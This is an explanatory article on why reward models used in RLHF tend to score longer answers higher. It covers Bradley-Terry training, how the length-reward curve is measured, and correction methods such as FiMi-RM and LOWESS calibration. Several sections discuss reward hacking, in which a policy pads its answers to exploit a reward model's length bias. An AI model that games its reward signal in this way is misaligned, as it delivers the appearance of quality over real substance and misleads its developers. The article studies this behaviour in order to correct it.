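# Reward models and response length: curves that rise and then fall, and what they show

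## How reward models score answers, and what they could learn about length

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, as an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers train it on human or AI judgements about which of two answers is better, and then use it to improve the language models behind chatbots, because a reward model can score far more answers than people could read. Longer answers often get higher rewards. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found strong correlations between reward and length on three different datasets in *A Long Way to Go*, and much later work has tried to remove this tendency.

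Reward can rise with length up to a point and then fall. For example, a reward model may score a 250-token answer to a question above a 100-token one, and an 800-token answer below both (a token is a word or a piece of one). A length-reward curve plots the average reward of many answers against their length. If the curve rises and then falls, it is non-monotonic, and the length at its highest point can be called the peak length. Direct evidence of such a fall is still modest. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a fitted curve that climbs almost in a straight line to about 100 tokens, flattens, and in some cases dips slightly.

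Such a curve could mean that the reward model has learned to favor longer answers, answers of a certain length, or content that takes more words to express. It could also be an artifact of how the scores were measured.

### From pairs of answers to a score

Each record in the training data holds a prompt, the answer a judge preferred and the answer the judge rejected. It contains no absolute grade and usually no reason for the choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating these labels as ground truth, because people make them under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

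The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the version that reward models use. Give each answer a hidden strength p, a positive number, and suppose that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e raised to the power r, where r can be any number, and divide through by the strength of A. The result is

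P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward. Two answers with equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to lower its average penalty, which for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.69 when the network scores the two answers equally, 0.31 when it scores the preferred answer higher by 1, and 1.31 when it scores the preferred answer lower by 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The network can therefore lower the penalty by using any property that tends to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, possibly including length, whether or not the judges cared about it.

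Even a tiny bonus per token can have a large effect. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for every token, regardless of content. If two equally good answers differ by 100 tokens, the longer one scores 1 point higher. Since sigmoid(1) is 0.73, the formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 300 tokens, the chance rises to 95%. To tie with an answer 100 tokens longer, the shorter answer would need to score a full point higher on quality.

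The formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt changes nothing. Training therefore determines how answers to the same prompt compare with one another, but not whether a reward of 2 for a recipe means more than a reward of 1 for a piece of code. This matters a great deal when someone draws a single curve through answers to thousands of prompts.

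A typical reward model is a language model with a small extra layer on top. The model processes the prompt and the answer token by token, and the extra layer converts its internal state at the final token into one number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, both in training and in use. Because the reward is computed at the final token and not summed over the answer, an 800-token answer doesn't automatically score higher or lower than a 100-token one. Any dependence on length has to come from what the network has learned.

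### How developers use the score

The main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the policy from drifting into nonsense, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy then maximises

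average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known solution. In the ideal policy, the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(reward/β).

That expression shows that a small length bonus can have a large effect. In the earlier example, two equally good answers are 100 tokens apart and the bonus is 0.01 per token. If the starting model produces them equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy produces the longer one e^10, or about 22,000, times as often. Training runs generally stop well before they reach this ideal, but they move towards it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a run in which the average answer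 grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward model. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward, leaving the policy unchanged. Even so, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that just keeping high-scoring outputs can concentrate a score's errors. If the N answers are equally good and the reward model adds a bonus per token, best-of-N returns the longest. If the reward instead peaks at 250 tokens, it returns one near 250. Best-of-N can only select from the lengths the policy already writes, while reinforcement learning can change what the policy writes.

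Researchers call it reward hacking when optimising the score makes the answers worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, which is poor performance on the true goal caused by optimising an imperfect stand-in for it. They call a stand-in unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they prove that, over all possible randomised policies, this holds only in trivial cases where one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a threshold that is easier to apply, counting it as hacking when the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) say that the most common kind of hacking exploits surface features such as wordiness.

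However, longer answers are not always hacking. A policy that writes more is doing what its developers wanted if the extra tokens add substance, meaning relevant, correct content that makes the answer better, but it is exploiting a flaw if they are padding, which adds length without substance. The two cases also need different remedies. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the reward during training, and average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the policy also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41.

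### Four explanations of a length-reward curve

An *unbounded length preference* is a learned preference in which more text always adds reward. The bonus of 0.01 per token is the simplest case. A network can learn such a bonus even when the judges never cared about length. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which the preference depends on content alone, but a hidden common cause makes better content and longer answers go together. The model gets only a noisy measurement of content, so length provides some of the information that the measurement has lost, and the fitted model gives length a weight of about 0.53. Because the fitted model is linear, the reward it adds for length has no upper limit.

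With a *bounded length preference*, the model rewards answers up to or around some length, and beyond it extra length adds nothing or lowers the score. Singhal and colleagues used a reward of this kind in one experiment: 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length, set to 250 on one dataset. The formula gives a 100-token answer 0.4, a 250-token answer 1 and an 800-token answer −1.2, so a rule that ignores content can reproduce the pattern of the three answers above. Such a preference would pull a policy to a particular length and hold it there. *LenGuard-GPC* (2026), a training method with a hand-built length bonus, increases the bonus in stages before it levels off, because its designers expected that a flat bonus above some minimum would make answers bunch just past that minimum.

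Alternatively, the reward model may give length no weight of its own and score only *substance, which runs out*. There is a limited amount to say about resetting a router. Up to that point, a longer answer tends to contain more of it; after that, the writer repeats things, wanders off or makes mistakes. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) offers a related account of AI judges, splitting an answer's quality into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which does. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports something close to the predicted behaviour in an automated grading system built on a language model. Meaningless extra text did not raise the scores, duplicating the response lowered them, and text with new information raised them a little. That system was not a reward model trained on preferences, so the result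 shows only that a learned scorer can behave this way.

Finally, the bend may come from how researchers collected or measured the data. Suppose the reward rises by 0.01 per token for every prompt. Trivia answers average 100 tokens and score 1, while how-to answers average 250 tokens and score 2.5. Answers to requests for full reports average 800 tokens, but the reward model scores everything under those prompts 7.5 points lower, so they average 0.5. A pooled comparison, which combines answers to different prompts, would show the reward rising and then falling with length, even though a within-prompt comparison, which compares answers to the same prompt, would show it rising throughout.

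Such offsets are expected, because training leaves the constant for each prompt open, and they can be large. In experiments with mismatched prompts, *Poolwise* (2026) found that swapping one wrong prompt for another changed an answer's reward about as much as swapping the answer did. Pooled and within-prompt results also differ in practice. When Lamparth and colleagues tested a published length correction on five reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length on one benchmark fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts, the four strongest models ended up with negative correlations. Only the within-prompt differences affect a policy, because both reinforcement learning and best-of-N compare an answer with other answers to the same prompt. Some problems remain even within one prompt, since the 800-token answer may have come from a weaker writer or may break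 off in mid-sentence.

Each explanation commits itself to something that an experimenter could check.

| Explanation | An observation it predicts | An observation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded length preference | Padding raises the reward of a 100-token answer and of an 800-token answer alike | A padded copy scores below the original |
| Bounded length preference | Padding raises the reward of a short answer until it nears the peak length | Padding goes on raising the reward well past the peak length |
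| Substance that runs out | The peak length is greater for questions that need more content | Padding alone raises the reward |
| Gathering or measurement | The bend disappears in within-prompt comparisons of answers from one source | The same bend appears when an experimenter changes only the length of each answer |

Most of the observations in the table involve changing the answers or regrouping them, so a plain curve of score against length can't supply them. A curve that only rises is especially uninformative because it fits three explanations. The model may prefer longer answers without limit, it may prefer them up to a length beyond the longest answer in the sample, or it may score substance on questions where longer answers are still adding some. If the three answers in the opening example had stopped at 250 tokens, nobody could have told these explanations apart.

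A fall in reward is more useful evidence, within limits. If reward drops between 250 and 800 tokens while substance stays the same, the model has no unbounded preference for length over that range. This doesn't show what happens at 3,000 tokens, a length that a policy may reach during reinforcement learning. In an ordinary sample, substance also changes, so even the conclusion about the shorter range is uncertain. With a bonus of 0.01 per token, an 800-token answer could gain 5.5 points over a 250-token one, lose 7 for its errors, and score lower even though the model has an unbounded preference for length.

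Mixtures like this one are probably common, and models differ. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared short and wordy correct answers to the same arithmetic problems. It found length bias, a difference in reward caused by length when substance is the same, in all five reward models it tested. An older model favoured the wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them.

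## What preference data can and cannot teach about length

Preference pairs determine how length affects a reward model's score only over the range of lengths that judges compared. Beyond that range the model extrapolates, so two reward models that fit the data equally well can give the same long answer very different scores. Within the range, a length bias can arise because longer answers won more often than shorter ones, but it can also have other causes.

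### What a set of comparisons determines

The training penalty depends only on the difference in reward between the two answers in a pair, so what the data can show about length depends on which lengths the judges compared. Suppose they compared 100-token answers only with 250-token ones, and 500-token answers only with 800-token ones. The data then show how the reward changes from 100 to 250 tokens and from 500 to 800, but not whether a 500-token answer beats a 250-token one. Raising or lowering the reward of every answer of 500 tokens or more by 10 points would leave the penalty on every pair unchanged.

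*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) restates a general theorem by Ford from the 1950s. For a fixed list of items, the Bradley-Terry model has a single finite best estimate, up to an additive constant, only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. An item that loses every comparison has no chain leading from it, so its estimated score goes to minus infinity.

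Preference datasets for language models fall far short of this condition, because a typical prompt comes with only two answers and nothing links them to the answers under other prompts. A reward model creates links by computing scores from features that many answers share, so a comparison between two recipes also affects the scores of two travel guides. This works only where answers share features. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if some score can reproduce the judges' choice probabilities, training on unlimited data recovers those probabilities, but again only for the kinds of pairs that occur in the data.

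### A worked example with a peak at 251 tokens

Suppose that longer answers contain more substance, with diminishing returns, and that judges mark an answer down slightly for every token they have to read. Their choices follow the reward

r(L) = 4(1 − exp(−L/150)) − 0.005L,

where L is the length in tokens. The value of the substance climbs quickly and levels off at 4, while the cost of reading grows by 0.005 per token. The reward peaks where one more token adds exactly as much as it costs:

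(4/150) · exp(−L/150) = 0.005, so exp(−L/150) = 0.75/4 and L = 150 ln(4/0.75) ≈ 251.

| Length in tokens | Reward | Chance of beating a 250-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.45 | 37% |
| 250 | 1.99 | 50% |
| 500 | 1.36 | 35% |
| 800 | −0.02 | 12% |

The peak at 251 tokens in this example comes from substance that runs out and a small dislike of length, not from anyone wanting answers of that length. If a question has twice as much substance to offer, so that 8 replaces 4, the peak moves to 355 tokens. Halving the dislike of each extra token also moves it to 355. The peak length alone therefore doesn't show whether the question offered more substance or the judges minded length less.

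Suppose that no answer in the training data is longer than 250 tokens. Every pair then lies on the rising half of the curve, so the longer answer always has the higher reward. A reward model could learn the true curve and give an 800-token answer a reward of −0.02. It could also match the curve up to 250 tokens and then stay flat, which gives 1.99, or keep climbing by 0.005 per token, which gives 4.74. All three have the same penalty on every training pair. More pairs of the same kind would not show which is correct, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that this sort of ambiguity does not, in general, depend on sample size.

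The same problem arises with smooth curves, so it does not depend on a sharp corner at exactly 250 tokens, which may seem contrived. The curve 2.13(1 − exp(−L/85)) rises, levels off and never falls. Between 100 and 250 tokens it stays within 0.03 of the true reward, and its predictions for any pair in that range differ from the true probabilities by at most about one percentage point. Telling the two curves apart from such pairs would take thousands of judgements. But the smooth curve gives an 800-token answer a 53% chance of being preferred to a 250-token one, when the true chance is 12%.

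Adding slightly longer answers to the data would not help much either, because the curve is almost flat near its peak. A 250-token answer beats a 300-token one 51% of the time, and distinguishing that from chance would take more than 10,000 judgements. It beats an 800-token answer 88% of the time, a preference that a couple of dozen judgements would detect. To learn that reward falls, a model needs comparisons between answers of moderate length and answers that are far too long.

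### Scores beyond the training lengths

Pukdee and colleagues measure this problem with a quantity called connectivity. For any two candidate scoring functions, they divide the disagreement on the training comparisons by the disagreement on the answers under test. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio across all pairs of candidates. In the example above, the true curve and the version that stays flat after 250 tokens agree on every training pair but disagree at 800 tokens, so connectivity is zero. The bound on the model's error grows as connectivity shrinks, and at zero there is no bound.

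They also measured connectivity on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Two datasets with many safety-related comparisons had low connectivity to the test answers, and the models trained on them reached 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity, reached 78.4%, although the gaps between its scores were smaller. This is weak evidence, because there were only four datasets and the one with the lowest connectivity did slightly better than the next lowest. They also did not test the effect of length separately.

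Preference data do not fully determine how a reward model behaves outside those data. An earlier experiment shows that its behavior also depends partly on the pretrained network it started from. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each task and model size from five pretraining runs, each followed by five fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seeds. On new pairs from the same source, the models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on both preference datasets. But when picking the best of 16 answers from a policy, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

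On length, however, the models all made the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts using the average score of five reward models, its summaries became twice as long, although the preferred summaries in the preference data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. They suggest that a policy can produce outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Agreement among several reward models about 3,000-token answers therefore doesn't mean that human judges would agree with them.

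The same caution applies to a curve that falls. If the fall begins beyond the lengths in the training pairs, it may reflect only how the network extrapolates, not the judges' choices. The fall is better evidence about the judges if the data contain many comparisons on both sides of the peak. To interpret a length-reward curve, readers also need to know the lengths in the training data.

### How often the longer answer wins

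Within the training lengths, the simplest explanation for length bias is an imbalance in the data, with judges preferring the longer answer in most pairs. Singhal and colleagues checked three datasets for this imbalance in 2023 and found it modest in all of them. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to open questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues whose preferred and rejected answers came from prompts for helpful and unhelpful replies.

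They then balanced the data. For each length gap, such as 20 tokens, they dropped pairs at random until the preferred answer was the longer one in half of the pairs. They trained new reward models on the remaining pairs and measured the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Reward-length correlation, before and after balancing | Accuracy, before and after balancing |
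|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72, −0.13 | 61.5%, 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55, −0.09 | 70%, 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67, 0.62 | 80%, 73.1% |

The WebGPT result is weak evidence that balancing works, because the model's accuracy was 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and a model that has learned almost nothing will not have learned much about length either. The Stack result is more convincing because the correlation with length nearly vanished while the model still predicted preferences fairly well. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation, so imbalance cannot be the main cause there. RLCD answers average only 45 tokens, and at that length extra words may often still add substance.

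Balancing the data to make a reward model neutral about length can also bias it against longer answers. Suppose the judges don't care about length, but answers that are 100 tokens longer win 60% of the time because they tend to contain more. To balance 100 such pairs, a developer discards a third of the 60 that the longer answer won. Among pairs of equally good answers, the longer one won half the time before balancing, but wins only 40% of the time once a third of those wins are gone. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would take about 0.4 points off for 100 extra tokens that add no value, even though the judges never penalised length. The small negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack fit this explanation, though they could also be noise.

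The link between length and preference varies widely across newer datasets. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the preferred answer was longer in 55% of pairs in one dataset, but in 82% of pairs in another that paired a larger Qwen3 model's answers with a smaller one's. In the human data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, preferred answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

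Such overall figures can hide a strong effect among pairs whose lengths differ greatly. *BA-DPO* (2026) analyses MultiPref, a set of human judgements, and counts an answer as markedly longer if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. One answer was markedly longer in 58.7% of the judgements, and the longer answer won 73% of those. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 1 point. The longer answers may have been better, so the figure does not measure length bias, but it does show how much length can help a reward model predict these judgements.

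### The Skywork result

A result from December 2025 seems to show length bias arising without any imbalance. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. The correlation between reward and length was 0.533 on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. They conclude that the model learned to favour longer answers even though the data contain no explicit preference for length.

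The paper's only evidence about the data is a footnote giving two averages. The prompt and preferred answer together average 622.86 tokens, and the prompt and rejected answer average 707.24. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the preferred answers are about 84 tokens shorter on average. This rules out the simplest explanation, that preferred answers are longer overall.

But preferred answers can be shorter on average even when the longer answer usually wins. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs, the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and in the tenth it is 1,300 tokens shorter. The preferred answers are then 85 tokens shorter on average. A reward model could reasonably learn from these pairs that a little more text is good and a great deal more is bad, which would produce a curve that rises and then falls. Li and colleagues don't report how often the longer answer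 won or how the result depends on the size of the gap, so we don't know whether the Skywork data look like this.

The correlation of 0.533 is limited evidence because it appears to pool answers to different prompts, and because a single correlation can't show whether the reward levels off or falls as answers get longer. A second model, trained with a method that discourages the network from encoding which answer in a pair is longer, still had a correlation of 0.468. Either the method removes little of the bias, or much of the correlation comes from substance that a good reward model should reward.

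### What else could produce the bias

One possible explanation is that models reward a feature that tends to accompany length, such as structure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the same Skywork data. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, judges chose it 65.5% of the time. If structured answers also tend to be longer, a model that rewards structure will give longer answers higher scores even if it ignores length. Structure probably isn't the whole explanation. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to make answers wordier while trying to keep other features the same, the models they tested preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

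Balancing preference data by length can still leave length correlated with answer quality. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites an analysis by Moya and colleagues of a related method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs. They attribute reliance on an irrelevant feature to two properties of the data: how much the feature favours preferred answers on average, which balancing addresses, and how the feature correlates with quality. Fein and colleagues likewise argue that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well, because longer answers often do contain more information.

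Some pairs may also be easier to learn from than others. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward gap for every training pair and found that most gaps stayed near zero. When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, whether it was right or wrong. A minority of easy pairs could therefore dominate training even in a balanced dataset. But when they retrained on the roughly half of the pairs where the model's confidence was low, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, though it fell further on Stack, from 0.55 to 0.31.

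*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models raters who don't examine every answer closely and fall back on defaults, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. A consistent default fits the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward model learns it as if it were quality. A default preference for concise answers would lower the reward as length grows, even where the extra text was useful.

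Other preferences about length can't all be reproduced by any one set of rewards. Suppose judges prefer 250 tokens to 100 and 500 tokens to 250, each 62% of the time, because the longer answer seems more complete. But when they compare 100 tokens with 500, they prefer the shorter answer 62% of the time, because the longer one seems bloated. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives every length the same reward. If nobody compares 100 with 500 tokens, the fitted reward rises by half a point at each step. If that comparison is the most common one, the reward falls. The same judges could produce a rising, flat or falling curve, depending on which pairs a developer collected.

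Better-chosen pairs can remove some of this ambiguity. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which a preferred answer beats an artificially lengthened version of the rejected one. This reduced the models' disagreement with human judges about wordy answers by only 3.4%. Such pairs don't isolate length, because the rejected answer was already worse before it was lengthened. A tie between a short and a long answer is more direct evidence, because it suggests the extra length made no difference to the judge. But developers often discard ties. The MultiPref analysis in *BA-DPO*, for example, leaves out the 26% of judgements that raters marked as ties.

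## Reward plotted against length in trained reward models

Preference data determine only part of the length-reward curve, so researchers measure it by scoring many answers with a trained reward model and plotting the scores against length. The early plots only rise, while a later one by Zhao and colleagues shows a slight dip. Almost all of these plots pool answers to many prompts, so their shape depends on which answers were included as well as on the reward model.

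### Early curves and the split of reward gain

Singhal and colleagues wanted to know how much of the reward a policy gains during reinforcement learning comes from writing longer answers. They trained policies on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD and collected answers from before and after training. They grouped the answers by length into 20-token buckets and averaged the reward in each. Reward rose strongly with length on all three datasets.

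The buckets can also be used to separate the reward gained within each length from the reward gained by changing length. Suppose that 100-token answers average a reward of 1 and 200-token answers a reward of 2, and that a policy initially writes 20% long answers, for an average reward of 1.2. After training, it writes 80% long answers, and answers of each length score 0.1 higher than before, which raises the average to 1.9. Of the total gain of 0.7, only 0.1, or 14%, came from higher scores within buckets. The other 0.6 came from writing long answers more often.

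| Dataset | Average tokens before and after training | Total reward gain | Gain within buckets | Share within buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came with longer answers. The estimates for WebGPT and Stack are rough because answers from before and after training overlapped little in length, so few length buckets contained both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. The share of the gain within length buckets was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The rest of the gain isn't necessarily all length bias, because longer answers may also have contained more substance, and sorting by length can't separate substance from padding.

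The high share on Stack is partly due to the limit on response length. The policies could write at most about 256 tokens, and the Stack answers were already close to that before training, so they could not get much longer. The limit also hides part of the curve. An answer that would have run to 400 tokens is cut off and counted in the last bucket, so a reward model whose scores started to fall at 300 tokens would produce the same rising plot as one whose scores never fell.

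*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots the scores that a reward model gave to 4,000 answers, and here too longer answers tend to score higher. The model was trained on HH, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. The direction can change with what the judges are looking for. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt was about −0.3. They suggest this is because short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless.

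### A fitted curve that flattens and dips

Many earlier corrections for length bias assumed that reward rises linearly with length. Zhao and colleagues wanted the data to determine the shape, so their three-stage method, FiMi-RM, fits a curve to a reward model's scores against length and then trains the model to stop following that curve.

The first stage uses two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, and trains an ordinary reward model from each on 30,000 preference pairs from HH, without correcting its length bias.

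In the second stage, a tiny network of about 6,400 parameters learns to predict the reward from the length of the answer alone. It never receives the text. Its input is a set of 32 numbers computed from the length L:

sin(L / 10000^(2j/32)) and cos(L / 10000^(2j/32)), for j = 0, 1, …, 15.

This length encoding copies a scheme that language models use to represent word positions. It uses waves, the fastest repeating about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 35,000. The network can combine these waves to fit many different curves, including ones that bend, but it can also fit random variation at lengths with few answers.

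The small network trains on the loss −|ρ(r, r̂)|, where r is the reward model's score, r̂ is the network's prediction, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. This correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a plot of two quantities follows a straight line. Here the line relates predicted reward to actual reward, so the relation between length and reward can still be curved.

Of all curves that depend only on length, the average reward at each length correlates most strongly with the reward, so the fitted curve estimates the ordinary pooled length-reward curve. Zhao and colleagues call it the length bias, but it also includes any difference in substance between short and long answers, and any difference between the prompts that produce them. The curve's vertical scale is arbitrary, since stretching the curve or shifting it upwards leaves the correlation unchanged, so the depth of a dip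 doesn't translate directly into points of reward.

In the third stage, the reward model is trained again to minimize both the usual loss on preference pairs and |ρ(r, r̂)|, so that its scores stop following the fitted curve. Training alternates between the reward model and the network that fits the curve, eight steps each, so that the curve keeps up with the changing reward model.

The curve comes from the end of the second stage, before any correction. It climbs almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then becomes noticeably flatter. Zhao and colleagues write that in some cases it slopes slightly downward. The plot ends at about 300 tokens. They don't report the size of the fall or a margin of error.

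The first version of the paper, from May 2025, a year earlier, did not report a fall. In it, Zhao and colleagues described a steep rise in reward up to 100 tokens and a slower, uneven rise from 100 to 200. Beyond 200 tokens they could not distinguish the relation from noise, and they concluded that extreme length neither raises nor lowers the reward systematically. Both versions used HH data and Qwen2.5-7B, but the earlier fit also penalised the squared error between predicted and actual reward, which ties the curve to the scale of the rewards, and it ran for 500 steps instead of 200. The flattening after 100 tokens is a firmer result than the fall because it appears in both versions.

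### What the correction changed

Zhao and colleagues split about 5,000 test pairs by whether the preferred answer was longer or shorter, to see how much the reward models relied on length. The preferred answer was longer in 58% of pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
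| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The standard Gemma model did slightly worse than a coin flip when judges preferred the shorter answer. After the correction, both models were much closer to equal accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where the shorter one did. Equal accuracy may not be the right target, though, because if the longer answer wins 58% of the time, it is the best guess on an uncertain pair. Even a statistically ideal predictor would then be more accurate when the longer answer wins.

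A fairer test is the average of the two accuracies, which treats both kinds of pairs as equally common. It rises from 64.2% to 67.7% for Gemma and from 68.8% to 69.7% for Qwen, though the change for Qwen is small enough to be chance. On this measure, the correction did not reduce the models' overall ability to recognise better answers. It could still have removed some credit for useful detail while removing more credit for padding.

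Zhao and colleagues then tried using the reward models to improve a policy, with best-of-8 and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For DPO, they had each reward model relabel 8,000 pairs and trained on those labels. GPT-4 compared the results with the starting policy's answers on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The win rates below are length-controlled, meaning they are statistically adjusted to remove GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

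| Base model and method | Standard reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, best-of-8 | 68.3%, 148 tokens | 72.6%, 125 tokens |
| Gemma2-9B, best-of-8 | 62.9%, 179 tokens | 66.7%, 123 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 58.6%, 254 tokens | 62.2%, 174 tokens |
| Gemma2-9B, DPO | 57.4%, 267 tokens | 59.5%, 189 tokens |

Answers became shorter in all four settings, and their length-adjusted win rates rose. The ordinary win rate also rose in all four. This is useful support, because a correction and a metric that both discount length could produce consistent results while both undervaluing detail.

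These gains provide little evidence that the curve bends. In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line, ax + b, which can't represent a rise followed by a fall. Because scaling and shifting length don't change the strength of its correlation with reward, this version trains the reward model to have no linear correlation with length. It reached a win rate of 71.7% in best-of-8 with Qwen, against 72.6% for the full method, a difference within sampling noise for 805 instructions. A polynomial, which can bend, reached only 67.1%, below the uncorrected model.

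### Local regression on 33 reward models

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) estimate the curve without training anything. They need only the reward and the length in characters of each answer in a set. Their main method is LOWESS, a standard technique for fitting a smooth curve to scattered points.

To find the height of the curve at 1,000 characters, for example, LOWESS uses a chosen fraction of the answers, those closest to that length. It gives each one a weight of (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance from 1,000 characters and D is the distance of the farthest answer in the group. An answer of exactly 1,000 characters has a weight of 1, an answer at half the distance D has a weight of 0.67, and the farthest answer has a weight of 0. LOWESS then fits a straight line through the weighted points and takes the line's height at 1,000 characters. After doing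 this for every length, it repeats the fit with less weight on answers far from the curve, so that a few outliers don't distort it. The curve can rise, flatten and fall because each length has its own line.

Huang and colleagues treat the curve as the length bias and subtract it from each answer's reward. They tested this with 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023, and accuracy rose by about 2.9 points on average.

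Subtracting the curve is correct only if true quality is unrelated to length. Write the reward as r = q + b(L), where q is the true quality of the answer and b(L) is the bias at length L. The average reward at length L is then the average quality of answers of that length plus b(L). Subtracting it cancels the bias and leaves

q − (average quality of answers of length L).

The corrected score measures how good an answer is compared with other answers of its length. This is enough when average quality is the same at every length, but if longer answers tend to be better, the correction also removes that advantage from the score.

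Even if a reward model scores only substance, long answers may average 2 and short answers 1 because the long ones cover more. A short answer slightly better than its peers might then score 1.2, and a long answer slightly worse than its peers 1.8. Subtracting the average score for each length leaves the short answer with 0.2 and the long one with −0.2. The correction brings the correlation between reward and length close to zero, as intended, but it also reverses a correct ranking.

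The assumption fails in the opposite direction on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues report in an appendix that always choosing the shorter answer gives 60% accuracy there, and about 90% on Chat Hard, its most difficult subset. When they varied how much of the curve they subtracted, accuracy was highest at 1.4 times the full curve, which made the average reward model favour shorter answers. Part of the gain on this benchmark therefore comes from the fact that its correct answers tend to be shorter. On HH, where the longer answer wins 58% of the time, subtracting that much would probably lower accuracy.

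Another of their tests supports the correction better. They used eight reward models with strong length bias to rank 184 language models by their answers on AlpacaEval, and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. The corrected rankings generally agreed with the votes better than the uncorrected ones did. If the correction had mainly removed substance that people value, agreement should have dropped. The test averages over hundreds of answers per model, so it doesn't show that the correction is fair to individual answers.

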